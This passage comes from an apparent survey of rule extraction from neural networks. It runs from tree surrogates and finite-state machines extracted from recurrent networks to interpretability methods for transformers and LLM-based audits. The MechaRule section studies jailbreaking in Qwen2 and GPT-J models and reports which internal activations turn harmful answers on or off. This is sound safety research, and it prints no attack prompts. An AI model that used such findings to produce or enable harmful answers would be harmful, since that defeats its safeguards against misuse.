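The penalties worked less well on an artificial task with only two inputs and a curved boundary between the classes, where they produced simple trees but relatively inaccurate predictions. Tree regularization, an older method that directly penalizes the tree's average path length, did better there. There is no formula for how path length depends on the weights, so this method has to train a second network to estimate path length. Schaaf and colleagues found that tree regularization took 30 to 70 times as long as their own method, and they got satisfactory results with it on only three data sets.

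Neither method helps someone who needs to understand a network already in use. Retraining produces a different network, and a tree that matches the new one with high fidelity may describe the old one poorly.

### Networks that are already formulas

It is possible to go further and build a network that can be read directly as a formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Its basic operations are simple arithmetic:

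- not *x*: 1 − *x*
- *x* and *y*: max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)
- *x* or *y*: min(1, *x* + *y*)

A unit can compute logical operations such as "and" and "or" exactly. Suppose it adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. With two inputs, *x* and *y*, and both weights set to 1, the unit computes "*x* and *y*" if the constant is −1 and "*x* or *y*" if it is 0. If every unit in the network has a suitable constant and weights of −1, 0 or 1, the whole network is a logical formula, so the formula has 100% fidelity.

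Training is the hard part, because it normally produces fractional weights such as 0.37. Leandro compares three ways of driving the weights to whole numbers, on six data sets with ten runs each. One method produced whole numbers in all ten runs on MONK-3, an artificial task, but in none on breast cancer data. The other two always produced whole numbers, but their units did not always match a logical operation, so extracting a formula can still require approximation. One of these two also gave the same answer to every case on five of the six data sets.

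Only one run, on MONK-3, produced a formula that needed no approximation. The formula was "not (body shape or jacket color)", where each name stands for a yes-or-no feature. It was right 97.2% of the time, far above the method's average of 71% on that task.

The main drawback of this approach is its low accuracy. The best of the three methods on each data set averaged only 60% to 71%. On the Cleveland heart disease data, the best average was 61%. In 1996, Craven's ordinary networks reached 84.5% on data from the same source, and the trees he extracted from them reached 83.2% with about 11 tests. Leandro also presents a five-feature heart disease formula that is 85% accurate, and attributes it to the method that tended to collapse. This is hard to reconcile with that method's reported accuracy on heart disease, which was 60% in all ten runs.

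If such a network were accurate enough, rule extraction would be unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar argument for using interpretable models from the start.

### Cutting down an exact rule set

The remaining option is to leave the network unchanged and describe it at several levels of detail. TREPAN does this as it runs, since its first tree has one test and each later tree refines the previous one. With an exact rule list, a program can instead rank the rules and show as many as the reader wants.

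Lal and Mithal ranked the rules from NN2Rules by how many training cases each one covers. Their lists contain only the rules for a positive answer, so a case that no rule covers gets a negative answer. They then kept only the rules that cover at least one training case. The table shows how this affected fidelity on all test cases and on those the network got wrong.

| Data set | Rules in the exact list | Rules kept | Fidelity, all test cases | Fidelity, network's mistakes |
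|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Lal and Mithal write that the first few rules account for most of the fidelity. This fits the income network, where 4% of the rules were enough for 99.2% fidelity. The exact list for this network is seven times as long as a list of all the distinct positive cases in the training data, because it also has to cover combinations of features that never occur in the data. Most of its rules therefore make no difference to ordinary cases. The networks for nursery admissions and cars offer little support for the claim, because their shorter lists still contain almost 90% of the rules.

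Even 553 rules are too many to read as a whole. The shorter lists are also probably much less faithful than the best possible lists of the same size. For the five-input unit, the best selection from the exact rules was less faithful than the best possible set at almost every size. This is because good short rule sets often contain rules that are slightly too general, and an exact list has none. The fixed feature order in NN2Rules also splits general rules into narrower ones. A program that searched for a short list from the start might do better, although its list would no longer be drawn from an exact description of the network.

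High overall fidelity can hide poor agreement on the cases the network gets wrong, as the last column of the table shows. On nursery admissions, the shortened list agreed with the network on 98.5% of test cases, but on just over half of the cases where the network was wrong. A simplified version of TREPAN had nearly the same overall fidelity (98.4%) but matched 87.5% of the mistakes. The figures for mistakes depend on few cases, since the network made about 32 mistakes on nursery admissions and 13 on cars, judging by the percentages.

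The short lists plausibly lose the network's mistakes because Lal and Mithal's way of shortening them removes rules that cover no training case. Those rules describe what the network does in situations it never encountered during training, where it may well be wrong, so anyone looking for its errors needs them. The exact list still contains them, and a computer can search all 12,802 rules for the income network in a fraction of a second. A person can therefore use the short list as an overview and have a program search the exact list for errors.

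## Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks

A feedforward network takes a fixed number of inputs, so its rules can refer to each input by name. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, and its answer may depend on a symbol it read long before. In the earlier example of accepting strings of *a*'s and *b*'s with an even number of *a*'s, changing any one symbol changes the answer, so a list of plain rules needs a separate rule for every accepted string. That makes 524,288 rules for strings of 20 symbols and another 1,048,576 for strings of 21. The two-state machine covers strings of every length, which no finite list of such rules can do.

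The machine suits the network because the two have the same structure. Jacobsson describes a recurrent network with two functions,

$$s_{t+1} = \gamma_s(s_t, i_t) \qquad o_{t+1} = \gamma_o(s_t, i_t)$$

where $s$ is the list of the hidden units' activations, $i$ the input and $o$ the output. A finite-state machine also has one function for the next state and one for the output. But its state comes from a short list, whereas the network's state is a point in a continuous space with one dimension per hidden unit. An extraction program therefore has to decide which points to treat as the same state.

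### The common recipe

Jacobsson's review found that most methods share four steps:

1. Divide the state space into a finite number of regions.
2. Feed sequences to the network and record its states and outputs.
3. Build a machine with one state per region and a transition for each recorded move between regions.
4. Merge states that no further input could tell apart.

The first step causes most of the problems. The oldest approach divides each dimension into equal intervals to form a grid. Even with only two intervals per dimension, 50 hidden units give $2^{50}$ cells, about a quadrillion. Later methods cluster the recorded states instead, so the number of regions no longer depends on the number of units, but the user usually has to choose the number of clusters.

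Any division also loses information. Two points in region A may lead to different regions, B and C, after the same input. The network is deterministic, but a machine that records only "A" can at best give probabilities for B and C.

For the second step, some programs try every input symbol from every region they discover. This produces a complete machine, but it may include many states that the network never enters in normal use. Other programs only observe the network on typical sequences, which is faster but leaves gaps in the machine.

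Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the recipe on the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of 0s and 1s that have served as a benchmark since the 1980s. One contains all strings without three 0s in a row, and another all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For each grammar they trained ten networks and ran the extraction with 3 to 15 clusters, which made 130 runs per grammar. The share of runs that produced a correct machine ranged from 50% to 100% and averaged 75%. The worst result was for a grammar whose smallest correct machine has five states, so the runs with three or four clusters were bound to fail. More clusters were safer, because the last step merges superfluous states.

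These success rates measure accuracy. Jacobsson had found no study of recurrent networks that tested fidelity separately, and accuracy and fidelity can differ here too. Wang and colleagues trained two small networks that classified every short test string correctly, but the machines extracted from them were wrong on 7% and 2% of those strings. On longer strings, of up to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes and the machines made fewer, so the machines classified long strings better but were poor guides to how the networks would behave on them.

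### CrySSMEx: splitting where the machine is unsure

Earlier methods divided the state space in advance, without information about how the network moved through it. Jacobsson's algorithm, CrySSMEx (the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), uses the current machine's uncertainties to determine where to divide the space next. It needs a record of the network running, in which each entry contains a state, an input, the resulting output and the next state.

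One of his examples uses a network with two hidden units that predicts the next letter in a stream of the syllables *ba*, *dii* and *guuu* in random order. The vowels are predictable but the consonants are not, so the network predicts no particular letter at the end of each syllable.

CrySSMEx starts with a single region, and hence a machine with one state. For each state and input symbol, it calculates the uncertainty of the output in bits:

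$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of recorded cases in which output $y$ followed. After *b* the network always predicts *a*, so the uncertainty is zero. After *i* it predicts another *i* half the time, which gives 1 bit. After *u* it predicts another *u* two times out of three, which gives 0.92 bits.

The program picks the most uncertain symbol, *i*, and collects the network states in which the network received it. It labels each of these states with the output that followed, then divides the region to separate states with different labels, assigning each state to the nearest of a few reference points. If one division isn't enough, it divides the parts again. It then rebuilds the machine from the same record, using the new regions.

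| Round | States | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | The output after *i* and after *u* |
| 1 | 2 | The output after *u* |
| 2 | 2 | The next state after *u* |
| 3 | 3 | Nothing |

In round 2, the program made three states, then merged two of them because nothing in the record distinguished them. Every output was now certain, but *u* could lead from one of the two remaining states to either of them. When only the transitions are uncertain, the program labels the points with the next state instead of the output. In round 3, it separated the first *u* of a syllable from the second, and it stopped because every probability in the machine was 0 or 1.

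Merging is difficult because the record is incomplete. For example, state 2 may be compatible with both state 1 and state 3 even though states 1 and 3 clearly differ. Jacobsson merges only states that are compatible with exactly the same set of states. This cautious rule can leave the machine larger than necessary.

A finished machine reproduces every output in the record, so its fidelity on those data is 100%. Its fidelity on other sequences isn't guaranteed. If the network never received a *g* in some state, the machine has no transition for that case. Jacobsson regards this as an advantage, since the gap shows which cases the record doesn't cover.

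A user of CrySSMEx can also stop after any round, because each machine in the series is a complete, if approximate, description of the network. Later machines are usually larger and more faithful, so the user balances fidelity against size by choosing when to stop.

### Size depends on behavior more than on units

Jacobsson next tried a task with strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. No finite-state machine can handle every length of these strings, because it would need to count without limit. He extracted machines from 100 networks with two hidden units each, using strings with up to ten *a*'s. All 100 machines had 11 states and gave the same outputs as their networks on the recorded data. However, 90 were of one type and 10 of another, which Jacobsson attributes to differences in the networks' internal dynamics.

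The older grid method typically needed at least 40 × 40 cells to match these networks, and the machines it extracted had between 25 and 70 states. So part of a machine's size can come from the extraction method.

On this task, CrySSMEx sometimes got stuck in a loop when it had only ten examples of each length, merging in one round what it had split in another. With longer strings, some networks made errors in complicated patterns, and the machines extracted from them grew with no sign of stopping.

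Jacobsson's largest network had 1,000 hidden units and over a million weights, which he set to small random values and didn't train. He fed it 10,000 random binary inputs and labeled each output by whether it had risen, fallen or stayed the same. In six rounds, CrySSMEx produced a machine with 19 states that matched the network on the whole record. The method can therefore handle a state space with 1,000 dimensions, but this network was an easy case. Because its weights are small, the effect of old inputs fades quickly, and a few recent symbols determine its behavior. With larger random weights, the extracted machines could grow indefinitely.

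The hardest system he tried had one variable:

$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t(1 - s_t)$$

The output again indicated whether the value had risen or fallen. At $a = 3.5$, the value settles into a cycle of about 0.38, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.87. The value alternately rises and falls, so two states are enough. At $a = 3.839$, the cycle has three steps and the machine has three states.

For other values of $a$ the system is chaotic. It never repeats, and tiny differences between starting values grow large. At $a = 4$, two sequences whose starting values differ by 0.0001 are usually unrelated after about a dozen steps. Points in the same region eventually separate, so no finite machine can be exact.

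Jacobsson ran CrySSMEx on six chaotic settings for up to 20 rounds. With more rounds, the machines generally predicted more symbols correctly before their first mistake, but the number of states grew exponentially, as did the number of states per correctly predicted symbol. The single chaotic variable required far more states than a thousand units that retained little of their past input. At $a = 4$ the computer ran out of memory after 15 rounds.

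### Two networks, 6 states and 190

If size depends on behavior, comparing two machines extracted in the same way should reveal something about the networks. Frank and Jacobsson (2010) made such a comparison in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*. An echo state network is a recurrent network whose internal connections keep their initial random weights, and only the weights leading to the output are trained.

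Their two networks had the same 100 recurrent units and connections, and both learned to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with 26 words. They differed only in their input weights. In one network, the weights reflected how often words occurred next to each other in the training sentences, so nouns had similar weights to other nouns, and verbs to other verbs. The other network had the same weights in random order.

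The 5,000 training sentences never had a male noun as a subject or a female noun as an object. The test sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys like girls that men see". To predict them correctly, a network had to treat "boys" like any other noun, although no training sentence began with that word.

Frank and Jacobsson ran CrySSMEx on 2,700 test sentences and 2,700 sentences with the familiar roles. To keep the machines readable, they reduced each output to the most probable of five word classes.

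| | Adjusted input weights | Shuffled input weights |
|---|---|---|
| States after round 1 | – | 3 |
| States after round 2 | – | 7 |
| States in the final machine | 6 | 190 |
| Rounds needed | 3 | 12 |

The six-state machine is easy to follow. It predicts a noun, then a verb, then another noun, and then the end of the sentence. If the word "that" comes instead, it predicts a noun and a verb before the end. All nouns, male or female, trigger the same transitions, and the machine made no ungrammatical predictions in the 5,400 sentences.

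The final machine for the other network is too large to read, but the early ones revealed some of the network's errors. By the usual measure of prediction error, this network seemed only slightly worse than its rival at predicting what follows a noun. The three-state machine showed that the network often predicted a second noun directly after the first, which the grammar never allows. The seven-state machine showed why the network did badly at the end of the test sentences. The network could reliably predict the end from only one state, and only a female noun led to that state. In the test sentences, the noun in that position was always male.

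Frank and Jacobsson attribute the difference in size to the layout of the state space. When similar words have similar input weights, they push the network toward nearby states, and a few simple divisions separate the groups. With shuffled weights, states with the same function lie far apart. CrySSMEx divided the space crudely, which probably made things worse, but it was equally crude for both networks, and the gap between 6 and 190 is too large for the method alone to explain.

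A network can still generalize well when the machine extracted from it is large. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici (2007), in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, studied a network with 1,000 recurrent units that made no grammatical errors on the new sentences they gave it. Yet CrySSMEx took 38 rounds, and the machines became very hard to read. The grammar allows several continuations at many points, and the machine had to reproduce which ones the network favored each time.

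Here too, the earliest machines were the most useful to a reader. The first, with five states, showed the network's main strategy, which was to predict "that" after almost every noun. However, it did not record whether the noun was singular or plural, so it couldn't predict which verb form would follow. The second machine, with seven states, could predict the verb form. The later machines mostly describe finer preferences that few people would want to read through, although Jacobsson argues that a computer could still use them to answer questions about the network.

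### Learning the machine by asking questions

CrySSMEx works from a fixed record, so it can't discover behavior that the record doesn't contain. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) let the program choose its own test strings. They built on L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from a teacher. The learner can query whether a string belongs to the language. It can also propose a machine, and the teacher must either confirm that the machine is correct or supply a counterexample, a string that the machine gets wrong.

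To answer the first kind of question, the program only has to run the trained network on the string. The second kind is difficult because nobody can check infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer it with a second, rougher machine, which they build by dividing the network's state space. At first this machine treats the whole space as one region.

The program explores the two machines side by side until they conflict, then runs the network on the strings that led to the conflict. If the proposed machine is wrong, L\* gets a counterexample and proposes a better machine. If the rough machine is wrong, the program splits one of its regions and starts comparing again. It stops when the two machines agree or time runs out.

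L\* always builds the smallest machine consistent with the network's answers so far, so it adds a state only if those answers require it, whereas a grid can add states merely because of where a boundary falls. But agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network, since both could be wrong about the same string.

On the seven Tomita grammars, the method recovered the correct machine from each network in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained nine networks on random languages over a three-letter alphabet, each of which requires a ten-state machine. Within 30 seconds per network, they extracted eight machines with 10 or 11 states and one with 155. On average, the machines agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, even at a length of 1,000 symbols. Network size made little difference, and the three networks with 500 hidden units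 per layer all produced machines with exactly ten states.

They also tried the grid method on these networks, with two intervals per dimension. It failed to produce a complete machine within 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had over 60,000 states.

A machine's high agreement with a network on random strings means little if the network rejects nearly all of them. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a network to recognize strings of letters and balanced parentheses, since random strings are seldom balanced. Each counterexample from their directed search let the proposed machine handle one more level of nesting, up to eight. With random sampling, the machine reached only two levels in the same time. The directed search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

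Another network learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that the network accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

The extraction failed in this case. The program produced a machine with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues report that this is common with networks that haven't learned the intended language, since L\* can't tolerate noise and tries to fit every irregularity. The counterexamples were still enough to show someone testing the network that it was faulty, and they are reliable because the program checks each one against the network.

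### Kolen's objection

Some researchers doubt that an extracted machine describes anything real. Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that extraction methods can return "illusory finite state descriptions" because some systems are sensitive to their starting conditions and because the measurements that turn a continuous system into symbols are coarse.

The way an observer measures a system can change the machine extracted from it. Suppose a value starts at 1 and halves at every step. If the observer calls every value above 0.3 "high" and the rest "low", the sequence is two highs followed by lows, which takes a machine with three states. With a threshold of 0.1, there are four highs and the machine needs five states. One machine seems to count to two and the other to four, although the halving process doesn't count anything. In Kolen's examples, as Jacobsson summarizes them, the same system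 can even yield machines from entirely different classes of computational model, depending only on how the observer divides it.

Jacobsson accepts the criticism and collects several replies. Some researchers avoid the problem by not modeling transitions between regions, or by not dividing the state space at all. Another reply relies on a 1996 proof by Casey that if a network robustly implements a finite-state machine, extraction can in principle recover it. The proof doesn't help with an unfamiliar network, since nobody knows in advance whether it implements such a machine.

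Blair and Pollack suggested in 1997 that failure to extract a machine could be informative. If the number of states keeps growing as the division becomes finer, the network probably isn't equivalent to any finite-state machine. Jacobsson's chaotic systems behaved this way.

His main reply is that the aim should be a good approximation. Practical tasks involve a finite amount of data, which some finite-state machine can always describe. How faithfully the machine predicts the network then matters more than whether the network "is" such a machine. This works for anyone who wants to predict or test a network, but it means giving up the stronger claim that the machine's states exist inside the network.

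Jacobsson's counting experiment shows why the distinction matters. Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite-state machine can process. The set of strings with equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s is a standard example. The 11 states in Jacobsson's machines probably reflect the longest strings he used, which had ten *a*'s. Some of his networks also handled longer strings correctly, so a reader who took the 11 states as the limit of those networks' memory would underestimate it.

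Wang and colleagues tested Kolen's point about starting conditions by giving the ten networks for each grammar different random initial states. With enough clusters, extraction was "very insensitive" to these differences. But the networks had learned simple languages for which a small machine exists, the favorable case that Casey's proof covers, so the result provides little evidence about networks whose behavior is chaotic or unknown.

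### Newer work and transformers

Recent studies still use small recurrent networks to investigate how learning works. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) examines a network that outputs, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Its extraction procedure works in the opposite direction from CrySSMEx, starting with a separate state for every input sequence and merging states when their activations become indistinguishable. Once training has made enough states coincide, the result is a finite machine that covers sequences of any length.

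Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are a less natural fit for this kind of extraction. At each step they can use all the earlier symbols directly, so they don't have to compress them into a single state. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that avoids this problem by treating the transformer as a black box. The method first approximates the transformer's behavior with a machine whose states are continuous, then converts that machine into a finite-state one.

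Other researchers look for states inside the transformer. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained to track a changing state while writing out intermediate steps. The tasks come from group theory and have 60 possible states each. In the small version, the researchers could sort neurons in a late layer by the transitions they respond to. They found similar structure in a version about six times as large.

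Networks don't always keep such states separate. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports on transformers trained on three languages, each defined by a finite-state machine. The transformers learned two of the languages perfectly. On the third, the best model predicted 98.3% of symbols correctly, but a classifier trained to identify the machine's current state from the model's activations showed that the states were intermixed. A finite-state machine would have matched that model's outputs on nearly every symbol, even though the model didn't keep the machine's states apart.

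## Rules extracted from language models, and rules written by them

GPT-2 reads text as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so even a text of ten tokens can take about $10^{47}$ forms. Text also lacks the ready-made conditions that a gauge reading or a patient's age provides. Someone has to define a condition such as "rude requests" or "questions about medicine" in a form that a computer can check before a rule can use it. Researchers therefore extract rules from language models for one task or one component at a time.

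A whole transformer can sometimes be translated exactly into a program, but the program can be enormous. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on one task each and converted them into programs in a variant of RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's own. Program length grows exponentially with the number of layers, because each path through the network gets its own variable. For finding the most common letter in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model one of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then reduced both programs to three lines, which count the letters and output the most frequent one, by deleting whatever had little effect on the output.

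Huang and colleagues counted a shortened program as a success if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. Where the models could handle strings longer than those they had trained on, they succeeded with all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. They failed on the three tasks and three languages where the models could not handle longer strings. A very long exact description can therefore correspond to a simple procedure, but only if the model has learned one. They doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied, though the model might contain short programs for particular tasks.

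### MechaRule: rules for one task

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present MechaRule in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. The method extracts rules for a single task and ties them to particular activations inside the model. The researchers tested it on arithmetic with numbers up to 299 and on jailbreaking, the use of prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. They used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2-7B and GPT-J-6B, which have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

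MechaRule starts with examples of the model's successes and failures. A language model inspects them and suggests yes-or-no conditions that might separate the two, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". The program keeps the most informative conditions, adds a few that the researchers wrote, and extracts if-then rules that predict when the model will succeed. Up to this point, the method is ordinary pedagogical extraction.

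In the second stage, the program splits the inputs by whether they match a rule. It analyzes inputs on which the model succeeds separately from those on which it fails, so changes in the outcome are easy to detect. It then picks a varied sample from each side of the split and uses a fast approximate method to shortlist activations that might matter.

The third stage searches the shortlist. The program replaces a group of activations with their average values and counts how many outcomes change. If the count gives enough confidence that fewer than 20% change, the program discards the group. Otherwise it halves the group and tests each half. If only one activation out of 1,024 mattered, this would take 21 tests instead of 1,024. The search works only if a strong activation still has a visible effect when the program also replaces the rest of its group.

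Finally, MechaRule extracts a new rule for each activation it has found. The rule predicts which inputs will have a different outcome when that activation is replaced. Sovrano and colleagues call a rule high-quality if its Matthews correlation coefficient, which can be read much like kappa, is at least 0.70 on held-out cases.

| Task | Model | Success rate | Activations found | With a high-quality rule | Successes changed to failures | Failures changed to successes |
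|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 97.6% | 28.7% |
| | Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 100% | 32.5% |
| | GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 100% | 17.3% |

(For jailbreaking, a "success" is a harmful answer.)

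In the last two columns, an input counts as changed if replacing *any one* of the activations changes its outcome, so Qwen2-7B had 135 chances on each arithmetic problem. The 72.8% therefore doesn't mean that anyone could repair that share of the model's mistakes without knowing which activation to replace for each problem. GPT-J's 100% on arithmetic covers only the 2% of problems it could already solve.

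Only 399 of the 1,749 activations (23%) have a high-quality rule. Interventions show that the rest matter, but the available conditions are poor predictors of when they do.

To find out whether the initial rules helped, Sovrano and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of dividing and sampling the inputs.

| Division of the inputs | Sample | Activations with a high-quality rule |
|---|---|---|
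| Extracted rules | Varied | 399 |
| Clusters of similar internal states, no rules | Varied | 342 |
| Extracted rules | Random | 258 |
| Rules extracted from shuffled labels | Varied | 124 |

Rules extracted after shuffling the labels don't describe the model's behavior, and searching with them worked much worse than searching without rules. The number of activations with a rule of any quality fell from 1,486 to 242. Rules that were close to faithful did best, but clustering came within 15% of their total, and choosing a varied sample made more difference than having rules.

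To check the search, the researchers tested shortlisted activations one by one in some settings. MechaRule had found 129 of the 133 strongest activations identified by these tests, but only 791 of all 1,198, using about 2% of the computation. It was much less reliable at finding activations whose replacement turns a failure into a success. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, it found 11 of 168.

The results for one task barely carry over to another. Only nine of the activations that MechaRule found in Qwen2-7B mattered for both arithmetic and jailbreaking.

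### Rules for attention heads

The alternative is to describe how one component behaves on all kinds of text. An attention head is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each token, it assigns weights that add up to 100% to the tokens so far, and its output is the weighted average of the information it takes from them.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. They first trained a sparse autoencoder for each head, a second network that rewrites the head's output as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognizable pattern. They then looked for pairs of input features, one at an earlier token (the key) and one at the current token (the query), that explain when an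 output feature is active.

Each query-key pair has two scores, which come directly from the weights. The attention score measures how strongly the query attends to the key, and the value score measures how much the key raises the output feature. If both are positive, the pair gives a "skip-gram" rule. For example, one feature in the first layer is active if "If" appears somewhere before "then".

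There are about 604 million possible pairs, so the researchers shortlisted 10,000 for each output feature and ranked those. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Each of their autoencoders has 2,048 features, so describing all the heads at that rate would take nearly 30 million rules, which would not cover GPT-2 small's other components.

Skip-gram rules also leave out exceptions. Another feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "://" comes before "com", unless the text also contains "twitter". "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is slightly negative. Because a head's total attention is fixed, "twitter" reduces the attention on "://", which weakens the feature. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this exception. Friedman and colleagues found signs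 of such absence rules in over a quarter of features in the first layer, and more often in higher layers. They also found a few counting rules, such as one for a feature that tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times.

It is hard to judge from the tests how much of a head's behavior these rules cover. The researchers checked whether the rules could distinguish the texts that activate a feature most strongly from random texts that don't activate it. Random texts seldom resemble the pattern closely, so the test is better at revealing missed cases than false alarms, as the researchers acknowledge. The rules fitted worse in higher layers, where features no longer correspond to single tokens.

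### Programs written by a language model

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of how an attention head distributes its attention in simple stories, and asked for a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. Claude then revised each program once, after seeing where its predictions were best and worst. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, at a total cost of about $150, or nine cents per program.

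They measured fidelity by the overlap between the real attention weights $A$ and the program's weights $\hat{A}$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Hayes and colleagues compared each attention head with all the programs for its model and kept the best match, which was usually a program for a different head. If a head gives one token 70% of its attention and another 30%, and the program gives the first token everything, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although their appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. A substantial share of heads scored below 60%.

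As in the study of tabular foundation models, the researchers intervened, replacing the heads' attention patterns with the programs' output while the models ran. They started with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, by as little as 16%. Removing the same heads did more damage in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, removal was no worse than replacement until about a quarter of the heads were gone, so up to that point the test doesn't show that the programs captured anything the model needs. Many of these heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which is easy to imitate.

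The programs only determine how a head distributes its attention, while the network still computes what information the head passes on. The programs can also call a library that analyzes grammar, so a few readable lines may depend on a lot of other code.

### A blinded audit of clinical models

A language model can also write a surrogate for a complete prediction model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data on about 11,700 stroke patients to train four kinds of model, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency. They set aside 7,686 later patients for testing, then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without being told about the flaws. It could run calculations and query each model for predictions, but it couldn't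 see the model's internals.

Each surrogate is a formula that adds up three kinds of terms: single inputs, inputs above a cutoff, and products of two inputs. It predicts the model's log-odds, a scale on which a risk of 50% is 0 and a risk of 73% is 1. Liu and Yang measured fidelity with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (s(x) - m(x))^2}{\sum_x (m(x) - \bar{m})^2}$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's output for patient $x$, $s(x)$ is the surrogate's and $\bar{m}$ is the model's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the average scores 0. Like other measures of fidelity, it ignores what actually happened to the patients.

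For comparison, they fitted an "analyst's surrogate" of 42 terms to each model.

| Audited model | $R^2$, GPT-6 Astra | $R^2$, analyst | Average error, GPT-6 Astra | Average error, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
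| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

At a predicted risk of 50%, the overall average errors correspond to about three percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and nearly five for the analyst. But the analyst's surrogate had a fixed form, with smooth curves for three inputs and only two products of inputs, both chosen in advance. It could not represent abrupt steps or unusual subgroups well, and most of the planted flaws were one or the other. GPT-6 Astra therefore outperformed a standard method, but a skilled analyst who studied each model individually might have done so too.

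The neural networks were the hardest models to describe, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be. This is probably because the surrogates can express only some kinds of terms. An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per input and a few interactions between pairs, which is close to what the surrogates can express. A hidden unit in a network can combine many inputs at once. For the unit that is on when at least three of its five inputs are true, the best sum of single-input and pairwise terms reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.70, if all combinations of inputs are equally common. The analyst's surrogates, which are built from similar terms, were also least faithful for the networks.

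Seeing the weights hardly helped. For the two unflawed networks, $R^2$ was 0.951 with access and 0.947 without. A companion study on simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), also found no measurable benefit for networks with up to 38,401 weights. When GPT-6 Astra had no calculation tool, its surrogates became unreliable at about 3,500 weights. Other work suggests that language models struggle to trace a network's computation from its weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found no evidence that they did so for small image networks, and *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reported success for toy transformers only when the computation was divided into explicit steps.

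The planted flaws were of three kinds, with eight examples of each:

- The model underestimates the risk for a subgroup of patients, for example giving 27% where the original gives 50%.
- A known risk factor has the opposite of its normal effect.
- The risk jumps abruptly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

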